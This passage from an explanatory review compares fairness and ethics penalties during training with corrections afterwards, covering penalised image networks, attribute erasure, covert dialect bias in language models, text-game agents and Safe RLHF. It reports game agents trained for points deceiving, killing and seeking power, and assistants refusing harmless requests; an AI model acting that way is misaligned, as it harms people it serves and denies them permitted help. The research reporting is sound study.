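Real models learn imperfectly, and the two procedures gave different results. For the X-ray experiment, Autor and colleagues used 91,324 chest images, each labelled with one disease or none, and trained a 121-layer network for 40 passes through the training data. They weighted one disease at a time by 99 to 1 against every other label. For the second experiment, they took an image model that other researchers had trained on a large collection and trained it further on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs. They gave the extra weight to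 the hardest class in each set, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. They ran every version five times. The table gives the average weighted loss and the average weighted score for correct classifications on test images.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Score, weights in training | Score, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
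| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Models trained without the weights and adjusted afterwards had a lower weighted loss in every comparison than models trained on that loss. The reduction was 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. The final classifications improved less, and for two of the diseases they didn't improve at all. Without the adjustment, the unweighted pneumonia model did worse than the weighted one.

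Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two things a model learns from its loss, which are how to tell cases apart and how to decide once it has. Weighting gets the decision rule right but can make the model worse at telling cases apart.

Suppose half the images in a set show pneumonia, and the network could learn a pattern that splits the set into two halves, one with a 90% risk and the other with a 10% risk. In ordinary training, learning the pattern reduces the average loss on these images from 0.69 to 0.33. Now suppose pneumonia has a weight of 1.98 and its absence a weight of 0.02, which keeps the ratio at 99 to 1 and the average weight at 1. Before the network learns the pattern, its best output for every image is 99%. Learning the pattern changes the output to 99.9% for one half and 92% for the other, but reduces the loss only from 0.056 to 0.039. This reduction is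 about a twentieth of the one in ordinary training, so gradient descent pushes the network towards the pattern much less strongly. Multiplying all the weights by 20 wouldn't help in practice, because developers would have to take smaller training steps to compensate.

The explanation is less certain than the result. A doctor would flag both halves of that set anyway, so the pattern matters only if it helps the network with other patients. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the effect can also reverse at very low risks. For example, if the pattern divides patients with a 1% risk into halves with 0.1% and 1.9%, learning it reduces the weighted loss slightly more than it reduces the ordinary loss. Only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, so many of the useful distinctions may have been of this kind.

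The study also concerns the relative weight of errors, not gaps between groups. Autor and colleagues did not test whether a parity penalty, which compares groups, weakens learning in the same way. But their result undermines the general assumption that a model learns an objective best by training on it.

### When a correction is not enough

The most practical argument for training-time methods is that they need data on group membership only during training, whereas separate cut-offs need it for every applicant. US law also prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently because of race or sex, so a lender that openly set a lower cut-off for one race would take a serious legal risk.

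Some corrections avoid the problem too. FRAPPÉ uses only the application, and *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) describes a method that uses estimated group membership. Ţifrea and colleagues object to estimating a person's group explicitly, both on ethical grounds and because biased data can make the estimates harmful. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) notes that corrections can also conflict with individual fairness.

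Adjusting a cut-off also requires a score to apply it to. A chat assistant might have a score for deciding whether to refuse a question, but a page of medical advice has no single number that a developer could adjust to make wrong doses rarer. The developer could filter the finished answers, or generate several and choose the best. That helps only if the model produces a good answer, and training may be the only way to make sure it does.

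Another worry about correcting decisions afterwards is that anyone who controls the lender's system can delete the separate cut-offs, or FRAPPÉ's added model, and get the original classifier back. A penalised model has no separate part to delete, but unprocessing can remove its fairness using only the model's scores and some records with known outcomes and groups. When Cruz and Hardt applied unprocessing to models trained under fairness constraints on the income data, those models became about as accurate and as unequal as ordinary ones, so building fairness into training had not made it much harder to remove.

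Training might offer better protection if it changed what the model computes internally. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) describes its training method as aimed at bias in the model's internal representations and its correction as adjusting only the outputs. However, using the training method followed by the correction usually gave results between those of the two methods used alone.

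Neither approach can determine why two groups' scores differ if it uses only scores, outcomes and group membership. Hardt and colleagues show this with two hypothetical lending scenarios. In one, the most accurate score combines an applicant's financial history with a feature that only indicates group membership, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which directly determines the chance of repayment but differs between the groups. Only the first looks like profiling, but Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that scores, outcomes and group membership have the same joint distribution in both. A penalty or correction calculated from those three quantities would therefore require the same change to lending decisions in both scenarios.

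## What a penalised model learns internally

A neural network can equalise approval rates in two ways. It processes its input in layers, each a list of numbers calculated from the layer before, and combines the last layer's numbers into a score. These numbers are the network's internal representation of the applicant. To satisfy demographic parity, the network could stop representing the protected attribute, so that nothing in the last layer differs systematically between the groups. Or it could detect each applicant's group and shift the score until the approval rates match. The approval gap is zero in both cases, so a penalty on the gap does not favour removing the attribute over detecting it.

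### Why accuracy favours detecting the group

The task loss does reward detecting the group. Suppose a lender approves everyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, and wants to narrow the approval gap between groups. It adds the fewest errors by changing its least certain decisions.

The changes that reduce accuracy least are approving people in group B just below the cut-off and rejecting people in group A just above it. After enough of these changes, the lender has a lower cut-off for group B, say 45%, and a higher one for group A, say 55%. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) prove in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that no other rule with the same approval rates is more accurate.

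A model that never receives the applicant's group can still apply this rule if the other inputs reveal the group. If they reveal it completely, a flexible enough model can copy any rule that uses group membership directly. With only partial information, the model can only estimate the group, so it will treat some people as members of the wrong one.

Lipton and colleagues trained a hiring model on 2,000 made-up job applicants, using a fairness constraint from Zafar and colleagues. In the data, past employers had hired only on experience. Men had an average of 11 years of experience and women had 5. Women also tended to have longer hair. The constrained model nearly equalised hiring rates for men and women by giving credit for long hair. As a result, it rejected several short-haired women who had more than 12 years of experience, and accepted some long-haired men it would otherwise have rejected.

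They found a milder version in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme, after adding artificial bias against women to the admission records. Gender was hard to infer from these applications. Given one man's and one woman's, a model could tell which was which only 59% of the time. The constraint made the model reject 43 applicants it would otherwise have admitted, including five women.

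### What penalised image networks represent

The theorem concerns the best possible classifier, which gradient descent might not find. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) examines what training does produce. The researchers trained ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, on the CelebA photographs. They chose nine attributes, such as smiling, young and male, and formed 72 pairs of one attribute to predict and another to protect. For each pair, they trained networks with twelve penalty weights from 0 to 30. The penalty was Wick and colleagues' squared difference in average predicted probabilities.

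They then froze each network and trained a simple linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from its last layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, a heavier penalty went with more accurate recovery of the attribute, and in 62 the relationship was statistically significant. The correlation in those 62 was above 0.49, so in about three-quarters or more of comparisons between two networks for the same task, the classifier recovered the attribute more accurately from the one with the heavier penalty. When the networks predicted CelebA's "attractive" label and gender was the protected attribute, the classifier's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

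The researchers excluded networks that a heavy penalty had made nearly useless, so those networks don't explain the result. They saw similar behaviour in a smaller network, in a second collection of photographs, and with a method that changes the training labels instead of adding a penalty. Fewer of the relationships were significant when the penalty used the absolute difference instead of the squared one.

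The penalty's gradient suggests why this happens. If men have the higher average score, the penalty pushes every man's score down and every woman's score up. The network can do both only by using features that distinguish men from women, so training strengthens those features. Kamishima and colleagues' small model did much the same when it learned large, opposite constants for its two groups.

### A network with two heads

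Being able to read gender from a network doesn't prove that its decisions depend on gender. Even without a penalty, gender could be read correctly from the last layer of the "attractive" network roughly 90% of the time. Lohaus and colleagues therefore built a network that uses gender explicitly and compared its decisions with those of the penalised networks.

Their network has two outputs, or heads, calculated from the same last layer. The first head gives a score f for the main task. The second gives a number g that is close to 1 for men and 0 for women. After training, the researchers combine the two:

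combined score = f + a₁g + a₂

Suppose a₁ is −2 and a₂ is 1. Every man's score then falls by about 1 and every woman's rises by about 1, which has the same effect as giving men a higher cut-off. Since each head is a weighted sum of the same numbers, the researchers can merge the two into one, and the merged network has the same structure as a penalised one.

For the "attractive" label, the researchers chose a₁ and a₂ to match the decisions of each penalised network. The imitation disagreed with the penalised network about as often as a second penalised network trained from a different random start did. They also removed a multiple of g from a penalised network's score, which recovered the decisions of an unpenalised network about as closely as retraining one would have done. The recovery was somewhat less exact for the smaller network and, with ResNet50, for the "young" label. The penalty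 had apparently left the original judgement in place and added an offset for gender.

To see how many people the offset affected, the researchers replaced each person's value of g in the imitation with the typical value for the other gender. When the imitation matched the fairest networks, this swap changed up to 30% of decisions, compared with about 7% for retraining from a different random start. The swap changed few decisions for the "smiling" label, where the penalty had reduced the approval gap only from 15 to 10 points.

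This evidence is strong but indirect, because the swap tests the imitation instead of the penalised network, and two networks can make the same decisions for different reasons. However, the penalised network's last layer also reveals gender more clearly as the penalty grows, which would be an odd coincidence if its decisions didn't depend on gender.

The finding has legal consequences. US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group) from disparate impact (a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more). A 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, even to help a disadvantaged group. Lohaus and colleagues argue that the two-headed network plainly treats people differently, and that inferring gender from a photograph does not excuse this. Courts accept systematic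 behaviour as evidence of disparate treatment, so a penalised network that makes the same decisions as the two-headed one could face the same charge.

Some legal scholars had argued that building fairness into a system's original design was safer than adjusting its scores afterwards. Lohaus and colleagues reply that this position depends on not knowing how the system works inside. One possible defence, they say, is that if the training labels were biased, two people with the same unpenalised score may not be equally qualified, so treating them differently need not be discrimination. They limit their conclusion to some methods on some datasets.

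### Penalising the representation itself

Lohaus and colleagues don't expect their results to hold for methods that penalise information about the protected attribute in a network's internal representation. These methods should push the network to remove that information, although they usually lose more accuracy. Whether they succeed depends on how well the penalty measures the information that remains.

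An adversarial penalty measures it with a second network, the adversary, which tries to predict the attribute from the representation. The main network trains on

total loss = task loss − λ × adversary's loss

so its loss falls when the adversary does badly. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried this on tweets. One main task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a happy or a sad emoji, and another was to predict whether it mentioned another user. The race labels were guesses based on dialect and location. After training, the researchers froze the main network and trained a new network, the attacker, to recover the attribute. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

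| Main task and attribute | Attribute recovered, no penalty | Attribute recovered, with penalty | Task accuracy, no penalty | Task accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

In the first row, the adversary identified race correctly only 49% of the time during training, which suggested that the network had removed race completely. But the attacker, with the same design and the same tweets, was right 56% of the time, and nearly 60% on new tweets. This is probably because the main network trained against an adversary that was still learning, while the attacker trained on a finished representation. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once sometimes helped, but none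 removed the attribute entirely. With five adversaries, the attacker's accuracy on race fell to 54.8%. With λ at 5, the network failed to learn the emoji task.

Simpler ways of measuring the information can miss even more. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Researchers had measured a word's gender bias by comparing its list with the difference between the lists for "he" and "she", then removed that component from words such as "nurse". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender and used a program to sort them into two clusters. After the removal, the clusters still matched the words' original gender leaning 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".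 With a second method, which changed the training loss to keep gender out of most of the numbers, the clusters matched 85.6% of the time.

More recent erasure methods have mathematical guarantees. LEACE adjusts a finished representation so that both groups have the same average on every number in it. No linear model can then predict the attribute better than a constant guess, at least on the data used to fit the adjustment. But the groups can still differ in spread, as they did with the linear fairness penalty, and a nonlinear model such as a neural network can detect that difference.

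*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes and four image networks. Given one person with the erased attribute and one without, a linear model trained on new data told them apart about 54% to 55% of the time. A small neural network did so 86% to 90% of the time.

He and colleagues also prove that linearly erasing an attribute associated with the outcome either reveals the attribute among people with the same outcome or destroys the linear information about the outcome. Suppose a score averages 1 for people who would repay and 0 for everyone else, in both groups. With the lender's base rates of 50% and 20%, the score averages 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Lowering every score in group A by 0.3 could erase this difference. But people who would repay would then average 0.7 in group A and 1 in group B, so among them the score would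 reveal the group, which it didn't do before.

Penalties that also detect nonlinear patterns come much closer to removing the attribute. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) compared erasure methods on text representations from BERT, an older language model. The best earlier methods left race or gender recoverable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. The paper's new method penalises a statistic that is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent, and it reduced recovery to about chance. It also narrowed the approval-rate gap in a sentiment task. This is expected because any decision based only on a representation that is independent of the attribute satisfies demographic parity.

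The amount of useful information lost varies a great deal between methods. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) used the same statistic as a penalty, and also trained the model to rebuild the original representation from the erased one plus the person's gender. Since gender was supplied separately, the erased version didn't need to contain it. On online biographies from 28 professions, accuracy at recovering gender fell to about 56%, roughly chance, while a classifier could still identify the profession 74% of the time. With Obliviator, at the same level of erasure, accuracy at identifying the profession was only 56% to 61%.

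Penalising the representation can therefore bring a model close to ignoring the attribute, if the penalty covers nonlinear patterns and a separate attacker checks the result. But these experiments erased the attribute from the output of a frozen language model, so its own layers still represented the attribute. Simai and colleagues also warn that erasure doesn't guarantee fairness, because a protected attribute can be closely linked to information the task needs.

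### Overt and covert bias in language models

Developers of chat assistants also train against bias, often using human ratings of the assistant's answers. Raters can easily mark down an openly racist statement, but they are less likely to notice that an assistant gives a slightly worse description of someone because of their dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues reported such a difference in 2024. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises their work as showing that language models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named the group, but judged writers negatively when only the dialect of a text implied their race. The difference was especially large in models trained with human feedback, which at the time included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This doesn't show that the feedback made covert prejudice worse, because the difference would also grow if training improved only the overt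 answers.

Bai and colleagues found something similar without using dialect, in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). They adapted a psychological test of word association, giving a model two names, such as John and Sara, and asking it to assign words such as "professional" and "kitchen" to one or the other. Most of the models they tested passed standard tests of explicit bias but still made stereotyped associations. *Could you be wrong* (2025) repeated the test with ChatGPT, which gave a biased answer but pointed out the bias as soon as that answer was questioned.

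*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that alignment training, which adjusts a model to fit human preferences, suppressed explicit bias but had only a limited effect on implicit bias. Larger models trained on more data showed less explicit bias and more implicit bias.

Work from 2026 mostly extends these findings. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, compared housing-related judgements about speakers of four varieties of English, including Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and found covert bias related to both the speaker's race and the dialect's prestige. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports stronger bias when a model directly compares texts in two dialects. However, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning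 before answering reduces implicit bias in some cases, so the associations don't always determine the answer.

Researchers still disagree about how much these associations matter. They may partly reflect statistical patterns in ordinary language, and a model can link kitchens with women without rejecting a woman's job application. The side-by-side study measured stereotypes and notes that the effect on complete decisions needs further research. But *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Bai and colleagues' measure predicts the decisions models make in tests, which makes the associations hard to dismiss as harmless.

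### Whether a model should notice groups

A model sometimes has to notice protected attributes to treat people fairly. An assistant that couldn't recognise African American English, for example, would have trouble understanding it.

Erasing information can also harm the people it concerns. A study by He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, some of which showed a chest tube, a sign of past treatment that a hospital might want to keep private. Before erasure, a linear model given one image with a collapsed lung and one without could identify the right one 91% of the time. After LEACE erased the information about tubes, this fell to 73%, and collapsed lungs became harder to detect in patients with a tube than in patients without one. Some of the original accuracy came from using tubes as a shortcut, since doctors insert them after finding a collapsed lung, but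 detection also got worse when neither patient had a tube. When the researchers erased only the information about tubes that the diagnosis didn't already provide, accuracy was 87%.

Lipton and colleagues argue that a decision-maker who treats groups differently should do so openly. Separate cut-offs for each group preserve the ranking within it, so long hair doesn't move an applicant ahead of a better-qualified person of the same gender. The decision-maker can also guarantee that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place, and the public can see how large the adjustment is. Fazelpour and Lipton add in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) that closing a gap without considering its causes can worsen the injustice behind it.

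Openly adjusting decisions by group still requires someone to decide which groups should benefit. Lipton and colleagues note that Asian students in the United States are over-represented in higher education and also face discrimination there. A rule based on admission rates would treat them as the advantaged group.

A hidden adjustment also works only as well as the model predicts each person's group. A woman whom the network classifies as a man gets the men's cut-off. If a lender's model uses addresses to detect race, and the lender expands to a city where addresses are poor predictors of race, the adjustment may disappear there even if the original bias remains.

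## Ethics penalties on agents and language models

A lending model makes one kind of decision, so a developer who moves it to another city at least knows which gap to measure there. Agents, programs that take a series of actions towards a goal, continually encounter new kinds of situations, and each action affects what comes next. A language model may have to answer almost any question. Researchers have tried ethics penalties on both agents and language models, and the results only partly match those for classifiers.

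### Text adventures with an artificial conscience

In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a scene and types an action, such as "open the door". *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) turned 25 commercial text adventures into a test of moral behaviour. The games award points for progress, mostly regardless of how the player achieves it. Along routes written by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

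A team of students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling every morally significant event. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is rated 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. An agent's immorality score is the total seriousness of its harmful acts towards others in one episode, so three attempted thefts count as much as one murder.

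The agents chose actions by Q-value, an estimate of the total reward that will follow an action. The researchers' main method, an "artificial conscience", lowers this value for actions that look immoral:

adjusted value = Q-value − 10, if a moral classifier's score for the action exceeds a threshold

The classifier was a language model trained on short descriptions of everyday conduct, not on the games. The researchers also tried an ordinary penalty, which subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action. They repeated both methods using the games' true labels instead of the classifier.

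| Method | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty on reward, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Penalty on reward, true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Penalty on Q-value, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty on Q-value, true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The artificial conscience reduced immorality by 39% and hardly slowed the agent's progress. This resembles Lin and Booth's finding that a moderate fairness penalty can lower accuracy very little. However, every agent completed less than 4% of a game on average, and a model that is far from the best can often become more ethical without performing worse. The expert routes, which finish the games, have an average immorality score of 14.12 even though they include few unnecessary immoral acts, so a more capable agent might make considerably less progress under the same penalty. Two games, *Starcross*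 and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the reduction in immorality, which fell in 22 of the 25 games and rose in three.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that adjusting the choice of action works better than penalising the reward, but the two penalties they compared differed greatly in strength. Taking 10 off the Q-value effectively bans an action, while a penalty of 0.5 on the reward leaves it worthwhile whenever it earns more than half a point. The difference in results may therefore be due as much to the penalty's weight as to where it is applied. They also point out that penalising the reward has the advantage that it can take account of an action's consequences, which the agent's typed command may not reveal.

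Most of the immorality that remained under the artificial conscience came from the classifier's mistakes, since replacing its predictions with the true labels lowered the immorality score to 0.13. The classifier answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly. Using its raw score instead of a threshold gave worse results. An innocent action with a raw score of 0.1 would lose 1 point of Q-value, and the agents completed only 3.08% of a game, with an immorality score of 2.42. Unlike the fairness penalties, a penalty on Q-values doesn't need a smooth approximation, so a fixed penalty above a threshold was the better choice here.

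The results also depended on which classifier was used to measure morality. Using one trained to judge how pleasant a situation is for the people in it resulted in more immorality overall than using the main classifier (2.44 against 1.90), but less of the most serious kind (0.040 against 0.054). As with fairness criteria, a developer has to decide which failing matters more before saying which model is better.

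The students had marked an act as bad if it had a bad aspect, even when circumstances might justify it. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) later checked these labels by showing crowdworkers the actions in context. The crowdworkers considered 81% of the labelled situations morally significant, but the finer details of the labels, such as seriousness, were less reliable guides to what people would find acceptable in context.

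### Agents that seek power

Pan and colleagues followed in 2023 with MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark of 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of actions. It labels 13 kinds of ethical violation, including deception, stealing and killing. It also records disutility, which is harm to other characters' well-being, and several kinds of power, such as money and social influence. Their artificial conscience, much like the earlier one, lowers an action's Q-value during training if a classifier predicts that the action is harmful. It uses separate weights for immorality, disutility and power.

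Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, reran this method on ten of the games and compared it with a correction after training. Their correction mixes two sets of probabilities:

probability of action = (1 − α) × trained agent's probability + α × ethical classifier's probability

At α = 0 the agent plays as it was trained, and at α = 1 the classifier alone determines the action. In the table, a random player scores 100 on each of violations, power and disutility.

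| Agent | Points, % of maximum | Violations | Power | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Correction afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 | 102 |
| Correction afterwards, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 | 96 |

Training for points made the agent commit considerably more violations than a random player. The penalty removed about nine tenths of the excess violations and lowered the score by 2 points, while the correction roughly halved the score and reduced violations only a little further. Cruz and Hardt found the opposite for classifiers, where correcting a good classifier matches or beats training it for fairness. A likely reason is that a lender can change the decision on one applicant without affecting the next, whereas an agent's actions form a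 plan. An agent that trains with the penalty can learn another route to the points, but a correction that blocks one step of a plan may make the remaining steps useless.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the correction, which targeted one kind of violation at a time. On the kind it targeted, it did much better than the penalty. At α = 1, for example, its killing score was 50, against 102 for the penalty, and its deception score was 65, against 98. But at that setting the corrected agent earned no more points than a random player, much as a classifier can satisfy a fairness constraint by rejecting everybody.

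Steering an agent away from one violation could also push it towards another. Agents that killed and physically harmed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. That may well be an improvement, but a developer who penalised only killing would not see the increase in deception and spying. Fairness penalties that reduced one gap while leaving or widening others had the same weakness.

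Mujtaba and colleagues also ran their correction in reverse on the agent trained with a penalty. For deception, killing and intended harm, violations rose nearly to the level of the agent trained only for points. Cruz and Hardt similarly removed the fairness from constrained classifiers by using new cut-offs. The agent result is weaker evidence than theirs that the original behaviour was still there, because the reversed correction itself pushed the agent towards harmful actions.

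When violations are rare, most of a classifier's flags can also be wrong. The classifiers in this study had an average accuracy of 89% and detected 90% of true violations. Killing appears in about 100 of some 20,000 labelled choices. A classifier with average performance would correctly flag 90 of these, but it would also flag roughly 2,200 harmless choices. About 4% of its flags would be correct, so a penalty based on them would fall mostly on harmless actions.

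### Ethical on average

The benchmarks above report averages, which can hide how an agent's harm varies between games. Suppose one agent kills one animal in every game, and another kills ten animals in one game out of every ten and none in the rest. Both average one killing per game, so a penalty proportional to the number of killings treats them alike, as does a limit on the average.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) tested a penalty that applies within each episode. The agents played Craftax, a survival game in which cows and other harmless creatures are easy food. Without a penalty, the agent killed at least one in 95% of episodes and scored about 37. An agent could grow plants instead, but near-total compliance lowered the score to around 31 or 32 with every training method tested. Because these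 agents could play the game, their 16% drop in score is more informative than the result in the text adventures, where behavior improved with almost no loss of score.

For the per-episode version, the researchers replaced the ordinary objective with one that counts the score only while the number of killings is within a budget:

value of episode = score × gate − killings

With a budget of one, the gate is almost exactly 1 for up to one killing and almost 0 for two or more. An episode with a score of 34 is then worth about 33 with one killing and about −2 with two. No other episode can make up for the loss. They compared this with a fixed penalty weight and with an adaptive weight that limits average killings, picking agents with similar scores:

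| Training method | Average score | Episodes with more than one killing | Killings per episode, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Adaptive weight | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Per-episode budget | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

Singh and colleagues describe the comparison as generous to the fixed weight because the fixed-weight agent scored a point more. But that agent also killed in 76% of episodes, compared with about half for the others, so part of its worse record comes from killing more often. Comparing the budget agent with the adaptive-weight agent is fairer, and the difference between them is small. The difference was much larger under a second rule, which limited how much wood the agent could cut. The adaptive agent broke this rule more than once in 55% of episodes and the budget agent in 10%, although one training run failed and the budget was less well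 tuned.

All the methods fell on roughly the same trade-off curve between average score and average violations. Fairness researchers who compare only average error and average gap would likewise fail to distinguish a single fair classifier from a collection of unfair ones whose gaps cancel out.

Another result in the study resembles the failure of the fairness penalty that vanishes when a model makes no errors on its training data. In one version, the researchers trained a small network to value episodes, using pairs of episodes that they had ranked by rule. Agents rarely broke the third rule, which forbade killing distant enemies, and the worst episode in the data had only one violation. The network therefore never learned how to value additional violations, and it rated some episodes with three violations above similar episodes with one.

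### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

Developers usually train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on workers' choices between pairs of answers, then use it to train the assistant. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, the most helpful answer is also the most harmful, so workers must decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and different workers will do so differently.

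Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, split the judgement in two. Their method has four steps:

1. Crowdworkers label each answer as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. They then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. The researchers train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. A positive cost means that an answer is harmful.
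3. They train the language model to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit, with a penalty weight that adjusts itself as training proceeds.
4. They look for prompts that still produce harmful answers, add these to the data, and repeat the process.

Crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. After three rounds, they judged 2.45% of the model's answers harmful, down from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, and found the new model considerably more helpful. Part of the evaluation set came from the same search for troublesome prompts that supplied the training data, so the result is better evidence about familiar attacks than about new ones.

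Dai and colleagues compared the adaptive weight with seven fixed ones: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The model improved mainly in helpfulness with the two lowest weights and mainly in harmlessness with the three highest. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, still rated the results below those of the adaptive method. This supports Ramirez and colleagues' case for constraints. But the search was coarse, with no weights tested between 2 and 5, and in the Virginia census experiment a well-tuned penalty had performed about as well as constrained training.

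The problem with averages also applies to this method. Dai and colleagues first set a limit on the cost of every answer, but it was too hard to enforce, so they limited the average instead. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 have an average cost of −0.1, which would satisfy a limit of zero.

Later work has tried to repair different parts of the method. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the cost model, which learns from both safety labels and rankings. Five answers to one prompt have five safety labels but form ten pairs, and a ranking requires one answer in each pair to cost more than the other, even if both are harmless. The rankings can therefore outweigh the labels and give a safe answer a positive cost. The paper also found that the cost model reacted to alarming words. When a user asked how a character in a novel could realistically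 pick a lock, the answer was that this is impossible without a lockpick and the character should call a locksmith. The cost model rated that answer harmful, at 0.80, and gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

This is the problem of stand-in measures again, and here a mistake can punish the very behaviour that the developer wants. Pandit and colleagues trained a new cost model on safety labels alone. They also replaced the adaptive weight with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

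average reward − λ × (average cost − limit, if positive)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a λ of 20 ensures that the best model under this objective exceeds the limit by at most 0.05, because a larger excess would add a penalty of more than 1, which no gain in reward could offset. Ramirez and colleagues exempted this classical kind of penalty from their criticism. The guarantee still concerns only the average, and training may not find the best model. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons.

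A model can meet its limit on a sample of answers by luck, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the limit holds with high probability. Cotter and colleagues had found the same problem with fairness limits that held on training data but not on test data. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the adaptive weight to models that also take images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer, which is closer to post-processing.

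### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, just as a lender who rejects everyone satisfies demographic parity. Over-refusal is a milder form of this behavior, where a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Researchers measure it by the share of safe prompts a model refuses.

Even a low rate of refusing harmless requests can produce many mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and an assistant refuses all of those and 5% of the rest. It answers no harmful requests, but it refuses about 50 harmless ones, so about five in six of its refusals are wrong. Like levelling down, these mistaken refusals make some people worse off and protect nobody.

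Labelling rules can encourage useless answers. Pandit and colleagues label an answer unsafe if it could help someone do harm, whatever the user's purpose. If a novelist asks about picking locks, a realistic answer would probably count as unsafe under this rule, while a useless one counts as safe.

One remedy is to limit both kinds of error. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) requires a high probability of refusal for every unsafe prompt and a low one for every safe prompt, with helpfulness as the main objective. These limits apply to individual prompts, so an assistant can't make up for refusing one harmless question by answering another. But in early experiments with about 30,000 examples, the limits did not hold on new prompts, and the researchers switched to a dataset of 330,000. They identify refusals by opening phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This method would wrongly count an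 answer as a refusal if it apologises and then gives dangerous instructions, and would miss a refusal that politely changes the subject.

Another remedy changes how helpfulness and safety combine. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for both, and the reward is high only if both scores are high. Multiplying them has this effect. Suppose a question touches on a dangerous subject, and the model could give full instructions, refuse, or offer general guidance that the safety grader finds slightly worrying:

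| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Penalty, λ = 0.3 | Penalty, λ = 1 | Penalty, λ = 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
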